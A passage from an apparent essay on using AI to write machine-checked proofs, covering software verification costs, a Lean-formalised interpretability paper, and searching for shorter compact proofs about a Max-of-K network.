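In early 2025, Gross thought that the leading AI models could already write the tedious but shallow proofs needed to verify software. He was then founding a start-up with Rajashree Agrawal, a co-author of the 2024 paper, to do this at scale. He saw the remaining problems as mostly engineering. An almost correct proof is useless, and verifying a program has traditionally taken 10 to 100 lines of proof for each line of code, so Linux, with about 30 million lines, would need 300 million to 3 billion lines of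 proof. Proof-checking software can also be very slow on large inputs. Gross calculated in his doctoral thesis that one strategy would have taken over 4 million years to check, and he attributes such times almost entirely to the software.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which studies how fragile interpretable replacements for networks can be, used generative AI to formalise its proofs in Lean, and Lean then checked them. This suggests that AI could also help turn the pen-and-paper arguments of Gross and colleagues into machine-checked ones, a step they left for later.

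Making proof search easier doesn't make the shortest proof any shorter. If every proof of a 99% bound for some network takes at least 2⁶⁰ FLOPs to check, no AI system will find a faster one. But the known proofs may not be the shortest, so AI systems could test ARC's pessimism about compact proofs by searching for shorter ones. A good place to start would be the OV circuit of the Max-of-K network, which every known proof multiplies out in full. A valid shortcut there would show that the full multiplication was needed only because people's understanding was limited. A long, unsuccessful search would be weaker evidence for ARC's view, because a shorter proof could still exist.
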